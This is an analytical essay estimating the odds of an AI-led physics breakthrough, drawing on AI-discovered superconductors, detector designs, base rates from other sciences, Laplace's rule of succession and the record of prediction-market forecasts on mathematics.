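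The forces turned out to be lopsided. When one particle floated above another, the pushes they gave each other could differ by a factor of two, because ions streaming past the upper particle leave a wake below it. For particles at the same height, the force at a distance ρ was close to the textbook form

F = (A/ρ)(1/ρ + 1/λ) e^(−ρ/λ)

in which A depends on the two charges and λ sets the range. Theorists had assumed that λ depends only on the plasma, but Yu and colleagues found that it is larger for larger particles. The simplest theory also says that a particle's charge grows as the cube root of its mass. They measured powers between 0.30 and 0.80, depending on the gas pressure.

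This is a new claim about nature drawn from a few minutes of data. People designed the networks around what they knew of the forces and interpreted the output, so the result isn't clearly AI-led. It still needs confirmation from another laboratory, and it interests mainly plasma physicists. But it shows that a level 5 result can require little equipment.

Language-model agents are also starting to run laboratory equipment. *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (2026), by physicists at the University of Maryland, describes six projects. In one, an agent set up a working magnetic-resonance spectrometer and brought its frequency to within about 1 hertz. In another, the agent's software worked out the orientation of every tiny magnet in an array from images too blurred to show them separately, which the group believes nobody had done before.

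### The search for superconductors

A fast laboratory test would matter most for the discovery of a room-temperature superconductor. Physicists can quickly refute a false claim to have made one, as they did with LK-99.

On 22 July 2023 a team in Seoul posted two papers reporting that LK-99, a lead compound containing some copper, superconducts at up to 127 °C at ordinary pressure. Their evidence included a sharp fall in resistance near 105 °C and a video of a sample partly floating above a magnet. The recipe used common ingredients and a furnace, and took a few days, so laboratories around the world immediately tried it.

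Most attempts to replicate LK-99 found no superconductivity. Prashant Jain, a chemist at the University of Illinois, recognised the temperature at which its resistance fell sharply, because the recipe also produces copper sulphide, whose crystal structure changes at about 104 °C. By 8 August a group in Beijing had measured the resistance of copper sulphide and found that it drops more than a thousandfold at that temperature. Others found that ordinary magnetism could explain why samples partially floated. In mid-August, less than four weeks after the original claim, a Max Planck institute in Stuttgart made pure crystals of LK-99, without the sulphide, and found that they were insulators with a resistance of millions of ohms.

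Physicists can confirm a true claim almost as fast. A group in Tokyo confirmed Bednorz and Müller's report of a copper-oxide superconductor within months of its publication in September 1986, and the two won the Nobel Prize in October 1987.

AI has already found new superconductors, though not very useful ones. *学者用AI预测超导材料，4种已合成并存在超导性* (赵, 2026) describes ElementsClaw, an agent from the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba and others. It screened 2.4 million crystal structures in 28 hours of processor time and listed 68,000 as possible superconductors. The leading database of known superconductors has about 2,000 entries after decades of work. The team made four of the candidates, and all four superconduct. One had been overlooked in an existing database, another was listed there with the wrong structure, the agent invented a third from scratch, and it found the fourth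 by analogy with a similar compound.

An international team that included Aalto University in Finland used a similar method. The team used its model to narrow the possible combinations of elements, then used detailed calculations to pick out two compounds whose atoms form a kagome lattice, a pattern of triangles joined at their corners. Xinhua's *研究人员借助AI技术发现两种新型超导体* (2026) reports that the team then made both and confirmed that they superconduct. Aalto University's *Researchers identify new superconductors, unlocking process that could yield thousands more* (2026) presents the method as more important than the two materials.

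These results meet the literal definition of level 5, or will once other laboratories repeat them, because an AI predicted that a compound would superconduct and an experiment showed that it does. But no one would call them breakthroughs. The best of the four ElementsClaw compounds superconducts only below 6.5 kelvin. Physicists have known since about 1930 that the metal niobium superconducts below 9 kelvin, and room temperature is about 293 kelvin.

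It may be hard to get from one to the other by screening more crystals. ElementsClaw predicts transition temperatures to within about 1 kelvin on average, but mostly for materials similar to those in its training data. The detailed calculations are least reliable for the copper oxides, which work at the highest temperatures but still lack an accepted theory. The data are also patchy and inconsistent, according to Smidt, because different laboratories use different probes, whereas AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was trained on one large, uniform archive.

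After screening, somebody has to make the material, and robots could speed this up. In 2025 a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that its robotic system, CRESt, had tried more than 900 chemical mixtures in three months and run 3,500 tests on them. It found a fuel-cell catalyst that gives 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium. An earlier robotic laboratory, the A-Lab in Berkeley, reported in 2023 that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, but chemists who went through its data concluded that none of the compounds was new. The robots had worked well, but the software had misread the X-ray patterns. This kind of mistake is easier to catch with a superconductor, because a human can measure its resistance.

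Companies are now investing in this approach. Former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researchers founded Periodic Labs in 2025 with $300 million, and the company named high-temperature superconductors as one of its first goals. In December 2025, DeepMind announced plans for an automated materials laboratory in Britain that would also study them.

### Instruments designed by AI

AI might also shorten the wait by designing better instruments. Mario Krenn, now at the University of Tübingen, tried this as a student in Vienna, when his group couldn't find an arrangement of lasers and mirrors to produce a certain quantum effect. According to the University of Vienna's *Artificial Intelligence Suggests New Physics Experiments*, he wrote a program in a few hours, left it running overnight and had a solution by morning.

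Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, applied the idea to LIGO, the pair of American detectors that first observed gravitational waves. Just ten mirrors and beam splitters can be laid out in more than 100 million ways, too many to try one by one, so they simulated a grid of cells, each a beam splitter surrounded by four mirrors. A mirror that lets all the light through has no effect, so one grid can represent many different detectors. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 adjustable numbers. An ordinary optimisation program, not a language model, adjusted them to make the detector as sensitive as possible, then removed any part that made no difference.

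After about 1.5 million hours of processor time, the search had found 50 layouts better than Voyager, a planned upgrade of LIGO. The comparison was fair, because the physicists had first tuned Voyager for each kind of signal. For the aftermath of a collision between two neutron stars, the best layout was on average 4.1 times as sensitive as Voyager. It could therefore detect these events 4.1 times as far away, which covers about 69 times the volume, and should record that many times more of them.

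A better design can save observing time. Adhikari told Quanta Magazine in 2025 that the AI's ideas would have made LIGO 10 to 15% more sensitive from the start. The number of detections grows with the cube of sensitivity, so LIGO would have made a third to a half more of them. It would have needed only about two thirds to three quarters of the observing time to collect the same number.

Nobody has built any of the 50 layouts. Krenn and colleagues say most would fit into LIGO's existing sites without new kilometre-scale vacuum tubes, but Smidt expects major cost and engineering difficulties. Krenn's lecture slides list similar work on microscopes and telescopes, which would be much cheaper to try.

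Several large instruments have yet to be built, which is the best time to change their designs. Lanchares, Mornas and colleagues (2026), in *Co-design of ground-based gravitational wave detector networks*, suggest using machine learning to choose the site, length, orientation and optics of new detectors together, with the Einstein Telescope in mind. So far they have tried it only on hypothetical detectors at two sample locations. *Building an AI-native Research Ecosystem for Experimental Particle Physics* (2026) proposes a similar approach for the second phase of DUNE, whose beam, target and detectors all affect one another. It suggests testing the methods on smaller experiments first. Either project might get better results for its money this way, but would still have to excavate its tunnels.

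### Where a major confirmed result could come first

Condensed-matter physics, the study of solids and liquids, is the most likely source of such a breakthrough. Researchers can start making a predicted material within days, and a second laboratory can repeat the work in weeks. If an AI proposed a compound that superconducts at 200 kelvin and ordinary pressure, physicists could probably confirm or refute the prediction within two months. How soon this happens depends on whether such a compound exists and whether AI can find it, not on how long it takes to build new facilities. Physicists can test dusty plasmas and other small systems just as quickly, but a result there is less likely to count as major.

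Cosmology comes next, because the data are already arriving. In March 2025 the DESI survey, which had mapped about 15 million galaxies and quasars from Arizona, reported signs that dark energy is weakening. The evidence ranged from 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations, depending on which other data the team included, and fell short of the usual standard for a discovery. Researchers with an AI-led explanation could publish a precise prediction now and test it over the next few years against new data from DESI, the Rubin Observatory and the European space telescope Euclid. These instruments have different sources of error, so agreement between their results would be stronger confirmation than a result from one alone.

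For dark matter, a good idea could save a lot of measuring. Experimenters search for axions, a dark matter candidate, with a device they tune like a radio, since an axion's mass determines the frequency of its signal. They don't know the mass, so they have to try one narrow band after another, which takes years. A theory that predicted the mass to within 1% could reduce this to weeks, if an existing detector could pick up the signal. Theorists have already made many such predictions, but the predictions disagree with each other.

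The discovery of new heavy particles will probably have to wait until the LHC restarts in 2030, and perhaps much longer. A breakthrough in quantum gravity will come last, unless a theory predicts something that astronomers or a laboratory can already measure.

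## What base rates say about timing

To estimate when a breakthrough will happen, forecasters often start from a base rate, which is how often events of the same kind have happened before. AI has not yet produced a major new theory or a major confirmed claim about nature in physics, so they have to count what AI has done in other subjects or what people have done in physics, and neither is a close match.

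### AI discoveries outside physics

AlphaFold is the clearest success. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists had tried for about fifty years to calculate the shape from the sequence. Kohli (2026), who leads science at Google DeepMind, recalls in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* that the company's program led the field's regular contest in 2018 but was still too inaccurate to be useful. A redesigned version solved most of the problem in November 2020. Biologists accepted the result at once because the contest is blind, using proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not published. In October 2024, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper won a share of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work.

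Antibiotics take longer. In 2019 a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used a neural network to search a digital library for molecules that might kill bacteria. Within hours it picked out halicin, an abandoned diabetes drug, which killed drug-resistant bacteria in laboratory dishes and in mice. Seven years later halicin is still not approved as a medicine. That is normal, since OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) puts the average time from finding a drug's target to approval in the United States at 10 to 15 years. *The Physics Department That Slowed Down*, a post on a personal blog, counts at least 75 AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials, up from 3 in 2016. The size of this reference class therefore depends heavily on whether a forecaster counts candidates or approved drugs.

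The same problem is worse for materials. In November 2023 DeepMind announced that a neural network called GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystal structures, 380,000 of which it predicted to be stable. Experiments and ordinary calculations had previously identified about 48,000 stable materials. Kohli equates the release to 800 years of scientific progress. But in 2024 the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined part of the list and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. A forecaster could therefore count GNoME as 380,000 discoveries or as none. At level 5, a material predicted to be stable doesn't count until somebody has made and tested it.

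Mathematics provides many more cases, most of them very recent. In October 2025 Ernest Ryu of the University of California, Los Angeles, used ChatGPT to settle a question Yurii Nesterov left open in 1983, about whether a fast method of finding a minimum always reaches one. *The Month AI Conquered Math* lists the disproof of a 30-year-old conjecture on 23 July 2026 and of a 153-year-old one on 30 July, followed on 1 August by ten results from OpenAI that would have cost about $2,000 in computing at the company's public prices. *167 Years, Then a Week* (Herbst, 2026) adds up how long all the problems that AI answered in nineteen months had been open, and gets about 26,000 years. Nearly all of that comes from problems less famous than the Riemann hypothesis, which accounts for 167 years.

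Calculating a base rate also requires counting failures, which are harder to find. Four mathematicians, including Terence Tao, published their failures as well as their successes when they tried DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system on 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine, the system slightly improved the best known answer to 23 problems, equalled it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Tao described AI's record at the time as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures".

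| Case | First result | Accepted | Prize or approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | 2018; accurate enough in November 2020 | November 2020 | Nobel Prize, October 2024 |
| Halicin | 2019 | 2020, as an antibiotic in mice | Not approved |
| GNoME's materials | November 2023 | Chemists dispute most of them | None |
| Nesterov's question | October 2025 | Within months | None |
| Erdős's geometry conjecture | May 2026 | By June 2026 | None |
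| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November 2026 | 21 November 2026 | Not possible before late 2028 |

Researchers accepted AI results quickly wherever a way to check them already existed. Outside mathematics, AlphaFold is the only AI discovery that is both major and undisputed. Deep learning took off in 2012, when a many-layered neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, so the rate is one major discovery in fourteen years across all the natural sciences.

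### Discoveries in physics by people

The table below counts a discovery about nature as major if it had won a Nobel Prize in Physics by 2025. It leaves out prizes for theories, instruments and techniques. It dates each discovery by the first convincing measurement, and choosing that measurement sometimes requires judgement.

| Decade | Discoveries | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s | Entangled photons that break Bell's limit on ordinary correlations; helium-3 that flows without friction; the charm quark; two orbiting stars whose motion revealed gravitational waves indirectly; the tau, a heavy relative of the electron | 5 |
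| 1980s | The quantum Hall effect; its fractional version; the W and Z particles, which carry the weak force; quantum tunnelling in an electric circuit; high-temperature superconductivity; neutrinos from an exploding star; giant magnetoresistance, later used in hard disks | 7 |
| 1990s | Ripples in the cosmic background radiation; a planet around another Sun-like star; Bose–Einstein condensation; neutrinos that change type; the accelerating expansion of the universe | 5 |
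| 2000s | The giant black hole at the centre of our galaxy; graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick | 2 |
| 2010s | The Higgs boson; gravitational waves, detected directly | 2 |

This gives 21 discoveries in fifty years, or about four per decade. The count falls after 2000, but that may only be because the committee often waits decades to award a prize. Prize-winning theories were about as frequent in the 1970s and 1980s, but hardly any are more recent.

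If discoveries arrive at random at this rate, the chance of at least one in a given year is 1 − e^(−0.42), or 34%. So even if AI led every major discovery from now on, without making them more frequent, the chance of an AI-led discovery within a year would be only 34%. If AI led a quarter of them, the chance would be 10%.

AI might make discoveries more frequent. But experimenters made several of those in the table unexpectedly, without a theorist's prediction, including high-temperature superconductivity, giant magnetoresistance and the accelerating expansion of the universe. Better theorists would not have made these discoveries happen sooner, but an AI that chose and ran experiments might have. Most of the others depended on instruments that took years to build.

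### The lag behind mathematics

Huxiu reports an estimate that physics will lag mathematics by 6 to 12 months. That would put a breakthrough between March and September 2027 if counted from the Navier–Stokes proof, or between May and November 2027 if counted from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

The calculation assumes that the same lag holds for every kind of result, which can be checked for the lower levels.

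| Level | In mathematics | In physics | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over half of the First Proof problems, February 2026 | About 60% of TheoPhysEval, September 2026 | 7 months |
| 2 | Nesterov's question, October 2025 | The gluon formula, February 2026 | 4 months |
| 3 | Navier–Stokes, September 2026 | Yang–Mills existence, October 2026 | 7 weeks |
| 4 | No clear case | No case | Unknown |
| 5 | Does not apply | No major case | Unknown |

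The pairs are debatable. If level 3 started from Erdős's geometry conjecture, which AI disproved in May, its lag would be five months. But none of the three measured lags supports a figure as long as 12 months. The lag at level 3 is short because the Yang–Mills proof was mathematics, so the same models could produce it with the same kind of training.

The estimate "six to twelve months behind mathematics" gives no date for physics to reach level 4 if mathematics has not reached that level either. In June, Burtsev and colleagues wrote that the deepest advances in both fields often demand new concepts or paradigms, and that no AI had yet been able to invent one. The famous AI proofs since then answered questions that people had already stated.

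One result from mathematics comes close to being a new concept. In October 2025, five mathematicians asked AlphaEvolve to find pairs of card shuffles that scored as high as possible on a certain measure of complexity. It wrote a program of about 50 lines. Studying the program, they saw that for some sizes of deck the shuffles between the two formed a many-dimensional cube, a structure that specialists had missed for fifty years. They had not asked AlphaEvolve about cubes, but they were the ones who recognised the structure. If this counts as a new concept, dated from their January 2026 paper, the matching result in physics would fall between July 2026 and January 2027, a period that is almost over.

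At level 5 the lag could cover only the idea, and the time needed for confirmation would have to be added.

Another method is to measure how long AI took within a subject to get from a first respectable result to a major one. In mathematics this took 11 months, from Nesterov's question to Navier–Stokes, and for protein shapes it took two years. If the gluon formula of February 2026 counts as the first respectable result in physics, the same intervals would put a major one in January 2027 or February 2028. This method avoids comparing physics with mathematics, but it uses only two cases and leaves out fields where a promising start led nowhere.

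To turn the lag into a probability, a forecaster must estimate how likely it is to hold at level 4. One chance in four seems generous but defensible, given how quickly physics followed at the lower levels. Both date ranges end before December 2027, so the chance of a level 4 result within a year would be about 25%. This figure mostly restates the assumption, since the dates add very little.

### Time without success

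A different approach uses only how long people have waited. It starts from the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century for repeated trials. If an experiment has succeeded S times in N trials, the rule puts the chance of success in the next trial at (S + 1)/(N + 2). Laplace derived it by treating every possible success rate as equally likely before the first trial. If there have been no successes, the chance of failing M more times in a row is

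(N + 1)/(N + 2) × (N + 2)/(N + 3) × … × (N + M)/(N + M + 1) = (N + 1)/(N + M + 1)

because each numerator cancels the denominator before it.

The difficulty is that history doesn't come divided into trials. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine a region that has had no earthquake for a decade. Treating the decade as one trial makes the chance of another quiet decade 2/3. Treating it as ten yearly trials makes the chance 11/21. They remove the arbitrary choice by making the trials shorter and shorter. If N trials fill the past time T, and M trials fill the future time t, then M/N equals t/T. As N grows, the fraction above approaches T/(T + t). The chance of at least one event is therefore

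P = t/(T + t)

Equivalently, the formula gives the event a 50% chance of happening within the next T.

In physics, one possible starting point is the gluon formula of February 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) accepted it at the time as a new result, but questioned how far the method would generalise. Counting from the formula gives T = 10 months and a 12/22, or 55%, chance of a major discovery within a year. Counting from the rise of deep learning in 2012 gives T = 14 years and a chance of 1/15, or 7%.

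| Start of the count | T | Chance within 1 year | Chance within 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning takes off, 2012 | 14 years | 7% | 22% |
| AlphaFold succeeds, late 2020 | 6 years | 14% | 40% |
| AI models solve five of six Olympiad problems, July 2025 | 17 months | 41% | 74% |
| The gluon formula, February 2026 | 10 months | 55% | 83% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 3 months | 80% | 94% |

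The answers differ because T is the only information the formula uses. A count that starts in 2012 includes fourteen years of failure, although a network that sorted photographs in 2013 had no chance of explaining dark matter. A count that starts with the gluon formula leaves out those years, but also nearly all the evidence that the task is hard. The formula also gives a 100% chance of success on the day the count begins, when T is zero.

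The hidden assumption is easier to see if events happen at an unknown rate λ. Sevilla and Erdil begin by weighting each possible rate by 1/λ, which favours no particular unit of time. But these weights can't be made to add up to 1, and a record with no events doesn't fix that, so they add one imaginary success. After a time T with no real events, the probability density for λ is T e^(−λT), and the chance of no event in the next t is

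∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) T e^(−λT) dλ = T/(T + t)

The average rate under this density is 1/T, so after ten months with no discovery, the forecaster expects more than one a year on average. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the formula is too aggressive when the observation period is short and there are good reasons to think that success takes a long time. Both conditions fit physics since February fairly well.

### Adding outside information

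*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* traces a similar fault in the original rule to its starting assumption that the first trial has a 50% chance of success. It recommends choosing a lower figure from reference classes or common sense. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains how Tom Davidson did this in 2021 to forecast when AI would match people at most tasks. In continuous time, the same idea amounts to adding an imaginary period T₀ without success:

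P = t/(T₀ + T + t)

The human record in physics, with roughly four major discoveries per decade, suggests a value for T₀. If AI leads a quarter of them, it should produce one about every ten years, so T₀ = 10 years. The chance of a breakthrough within a year is then 8% counting from the gluon formula and 4% counting from 2012. If AI led all of them, T₀ would be 2.4 years and the chances would be 24% and 6%. With T₀ at 10 years, the choice of starting date changes the estimate by a factor of two, compared with the earlier factor of eight.

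None of these versions allows for AI getting better. One way to include this is to measure effort instead of time. Suppose that the total effort AI has put into physics doubles every d years, and that each unit of effort has the same chance of success. Past effort then replaces T, and future effort replaces t, which gives

P = 1 − 2^(−t/d)

If effort doubles at a steady rate, the starting date doesn't affect the estimate. The chance of a breakthrough within a year is 75% if effort doubles every six months and 29% if it doubles every two years. These figures are high because rapid doubling makes all past work small compared with the next year's. They also assume that discoveries depend on more computing, which may be true of a long calculation but not of a theory that can't be tested without new telescope observations.

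A recent starting date worked much better than an early one for mathematics, but it would have worked badly for halicin. In September 2025, counting from 2018, when DeepMind began applying AI to mathematical problems, would have put the chance of a major result within a year at about 12%. Counting from the Olympiad in July would have put it at 86%. AI disproved Erdős's conjecture in May and solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September. In early 2021, a year after halicin's discovery was published, the formula gave it an 83% chance of becoming an approved drug within five years. Anyone who knew how long clinical trials take would have disregarded that estimate.

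Level 3 results in physics provide another test, because AI has already had three clear successes at this level: Yang–Mills existence, the Standard Model on a lattice and the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. When S events have happened in a fixed period T, Sevilla and Erdil put the chance of no more in the next t at (1 + t/T)^(−(S+1)). The chance of another success within a year is therefore 96% if we count from February, but only 24% if we count from 2012. The lower figure is hard to believe because all three results came within about five weeks, and a long record is misleading when the rate has just risen. The dispute is over whether the rate has risen for new theories as well as for proofs.

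### A chain of conditions

The other approach is to break a breakthrough into steps. An AI has to produce a candidate, the candidate has to be right, and specialists or experimenters have to confirm it by the deadline. The probability of success is

P = P(produced) × P(right, if produced) × P(confirmed in time, if right)

All inputs in the next table are judgements. There may be many candidates at levels 4 and 5, so "right" there means at least one of them is right. The level 3 rows are for the mass gap, because another level 3 result of some kind is almost certain.

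| Result | Deadline | Produced | Right | Confirmed in time | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3: a proof of the mass gap | December 2027 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 47% |
| | December 2030 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 83% |
| Level 4: an accepted new theory or explanation | December 2027 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 5% |
| | December 2030 | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 40% |
| Level 5: a major confirmed claim about nature | December 2027 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2% |
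| | December 2030 | 0.95 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 19% |

For the mass gap, nearly all the doubt is about whether an AI will find a proof. Several companies could attempt one, and the theory now has an exact definition, but the gap needs different methods from the existence proof. Once a proof exists, the remaining steps are fairly safe. OpenAI withdrew fewer than 1% of the results it released in October, and a proof checked in Lean should be even less likely to be withdrawn. The committee on the Yang–Mills proof confirmed the central result 15 days after the announcement. But *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, from a blog at Columbia University, complains that the committee had by then provided nothing on the press release's wider claims about quarks and the Standard Model. A forecaster has to apply the chain to one exact claim, because the rest of an announcement may take much longer to check.

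The numbers for level 4 are much less certain. AI will almost certainly help to produce theories that specialists take seriously, as it already has with Venkatesa Chandrasekaran's proposal for quantum gravity. The 0.2 for being right corresponds to about ten serious candidates in a year, each with a 2% chance. The 0.3 for acceptance reflects that specialists accept theories much more slowly than they reject them. A correct theory would have to survive expert criticism for months, and probably make a successful prediction, before most specialists accepted it. All three inputs are higher for 2030 because there will have been more candidates, better models and more time.

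The most likely route to level 5 by the end of 2027 is a material. AI will probably predict more superconductors, but one that works at a much higher temperature may not exist or may be beyond present methods. The 0.1 accounts for both possibilities and also covers predictions about dark energy and other subjects for which data are already coming in.

Multiplying these probabilities is risky because the steps aren't independent. Suppose there is an even chance that AI is about to become good at inventing theories. If it does, the chance that at least one theory is right is 0.4, and the chance of acceptance in time is 0.5, since the same AI would also help with checking. If it doesn't, the two chances are 0 and 0.1. The averages are 0.2 and 0.3, as in the table. Multiplying those averages by 0.9 gives 5%, but the true chance is half of 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 9%. A forecaster who estimates each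 step separately and then multiplies will tend to get too low a probability.

### Comparing the answers

The three methods can be compared directly only at level 4, because at level 3 the event has already happened and at level 5 the lag gives no date.

| Method | Main assumption | Within 1 year | Within 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag behind mathematics | One chance in four that the lag applies | 25% | At least 25% |
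| Time without success, from February 2026 | No other information | 55% | 83% |
| Time without success, from 2012 | No other information | 7% | 22% |
| The same, from February 2026, with T₀ = 10 years | AI leads a quarter of discoveries at the historical rate | 8% | 27% |
| Chain | The judgements given above | 5% | 40% |

Three of the five one-year figures lie between 5% and 8%. They agree partly by coincidence, since the methods have little in common and the chain's inputs could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The 55% figure deserves the least weight because it ignores everything known about how slowly theories gain acceptance. The four-year figures are more spread out, mostly because the methods treat improvement differently. The fixed-rate formulas assume that AI in 2030 will be no better at physics than it is today, which is very unlikely. The chain assumes a large improvement, so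 its estimate rises eightfold.

The estimate depends most on the level of breakthrough the question requires. In the chain, requiring a major confirmed claim about nature instead of a proof of the mass gap reduces the one-year chance from 47% to 2%. The question sets the level at 4, where the most important input is the chance that an AI's theories are right. Raising that input from 0.05 to 0.5 raises the one-year chance from about 1% to 14%. Raising the chance of acceptance in time from 0.1 to 0.6 raises it from 2% to 11%. The chance that AI produces a serious candidate hardly affects the result.

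There is almost no record of how often AI's theories are right, so a few new cases could change the forecast a lot. If specialists accepted one AI-led explanation of even a minor puzzle, such as an odd property of a single material, it would be better evidence about level 4 than another hundred proofs.

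## What forecasters have predicted, and how they did on mathematics

Very few people have published a probability for an AI breakthrough in physics along with rules for deciding whether it happened. The closest match is *Major physics discovery thanks to AI by the end of 2025?* on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on questions written by users. It asked whether machine learning would lead to "a major breakthrough in physics (including cosmology and astronomy)" by 31 December 2025. Traders put the chance at 3% in the final month, and nothing that year qualified.

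The rules on Manifold left a lot to the question author's judgment. A breakthrough had to change what most physicists believe or settle a long-standing question. It also had to teach physicists something fundamentally new about reality, and AI had to be essential to it. In the comments, the question's author ruled that a material that superconducts at 300 kelvin would not count unless it overturned the theory of superconductivity. Odd objects that an algorithm found in telescope data would count if they refuted an established theory. If the question had run until the end of 2026, traders would now be arguing about whether the Yang–Mills proof counts, since it answers an old question but tells physicists nothing new about nature.

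Other forecasts cover only part of the subject or look much further ahead. AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts* collects forecasts from Manifold and Metaculus, a site where users submit probabilities instead of betting. Accrue's *Manifold Creator* includes three questions about physics that don't mention AI, and the table gives the two with deadlines. *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, by the Metaculus user isinlor (2020), includes a date for the Yang–Mills problem beside its question. Metaculus' *When will an AI win a Nobel prize for the first time?* (2022) covers prizes.

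| Question | Forecast | Made | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI contributes to the first room-temperature superconductor at ordinary pressure, by about 2040 | 75% | June 2026 | AI Digest |
| AI discovers a theory of everything, by about 2050 | 30% | June 2026 | AI Digest |
| Physicists know by the end of 2030 whether gravity is quantum | 12% | Undated | Accrue |
| Physicists know by 2030 what dark matter is | 16% | Undated | Accrue |
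| Somebody solves the Yang–Mills problem, including the mass gap | Median May 2052 | November 2025 | isinlor |
| An AI wins a Nobel Prize | Median June 2039 | June 2026 | Metaculus |

None of these numbers is very reliable. Only 27 people had traded on the dark matter question. AI Digest's list gives an 80% chance of human-level AI before 2039 but 78% before 2040, and these can't both be right, because anything that happens before 2039 also happens before 2040. The finance researcher Richard Borghesi warns in Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* that prediction markets are less informative when the traders lack specialist knowledge.

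The wording of the questions also makes the forecasts hard to interpret. "Contributes" is a weak condition for a superconductor, since physicists already use AI at almost every stage of the search. The Nobel question also depends on the prize's rules. Scientific American notes that only living people, organisations and institutions are currently eligible. This may explain why the forecasts are so spread out, with a quarter of the probability before December 2029 and a quarter after 2081. Manifold's *AI: Major scientific discovery by 2030* stood at 86% for a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize in any science, but its traders disagreed about whether AlphaFold had already met the condition.

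Scenario writers have made bolder predictions. In one scenario covering 2025 to 2040, AI unifies general relativity and quantum mechanics in a new mathematical framework, but nobody can test it at the time for lack of data. The writer reasoned that an AI extremely good at mathematics would probably make some radical advance in the hard sciences surprisingly soon. Readers objected, much as Andreas Karch does, that physics lacks measurements rather than frameworks.

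### The record on mathematics

The same platforms and panels made many forecasts about mathematics before 2026, and most predicted slower progress than occurred. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 people, including experts in the subjects covered and superforecasters, who had outstanding records in earlier contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and the experts gave it an 8.6% chance. AI reached that standard that month. Both groups had also underestimated its scores on three other tests.

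| Outcome | Forecast | Made | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% and 8.6% | 2022 | July 2025 |
| AI solves a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030 | 31% | July 2025 | Navier–Stokes, September 2026 |
| AI solves one of 129 listed conjectures before 2027 | 29% | April 2026 | Probably met by the Unique Games Conjecture, October 2026 |
| Somebody settles the Riemann hypothesis | Median December 2059 | November 2025 | November 2026 |

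The second and third rows come from the Manifold questions *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* and *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?*, respectively.

Some traders relied on base rates. In Manifold's *Will at least one of the remaining Millenium Problems be solved*, one trader estimated that the problems had been open for a combined 500 years and had produced one solution. With six problems left and seven years to go, the chance of another was 6 × 7/500, or about 8%. Another trader wrote that anyone betting on yes must be insane or an extreme AI doomer. The base-rate calculation was sensible, but it would hold only if the people attempting the problems stayed the same.

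The Forecasting Research Institute also runs LEAP, a standing panel on AI. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), a survey conducted that August and September, asked when AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially assist in solving one. The median forecast among 277 experts was a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Many who gave low figures argued that these problems require deep new concepts, which language models could not produce. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof a year later.

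Yet the experts may still score well for 2027. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland points out that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute says so, at least two years after publication. He gave 2% for 2027 for that reason, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. His 2% will almost certainly score very well, even though AI solved a problem more than a year before the deadline. Some of the panel's low forecasts also reflected the two-year rule, so they overstate how much the experts doubted AI.

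Bettors on Kalshi, an American exchange, paid less attention to the rule. They can bet real money on when the institute will next award a prize. June 2026 prices in Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* implied a 13% chance of an award before 2028, even though a winning proof would have had to be published by the end of 2025.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis surprised nearly everyone. In August 2026, Scientific American's *No, AI didn’t just solve the thorniest problem in math* reported that a team at Anthropic had asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis, but Claude quickly dropped it and worked on a similar-sounding question instead. The proof came three months later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Metaculus had forecast a proof in the 2040s as recently as July and in about 2035 just before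 the announcement. He adds that many users don't keep their forecasts up to date, so forecasters probably expected a proof somewhat earlier than 2035.

AI forecasters did no better. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that nobody knows how far this skill extends to unusual ones. When asked for the chance that the Riemann hypothesis would be proved within 40 days, Claude answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Mowshowitz thinks its worst mistake was to overlook that a person who asks about such a short period may already have heard something.

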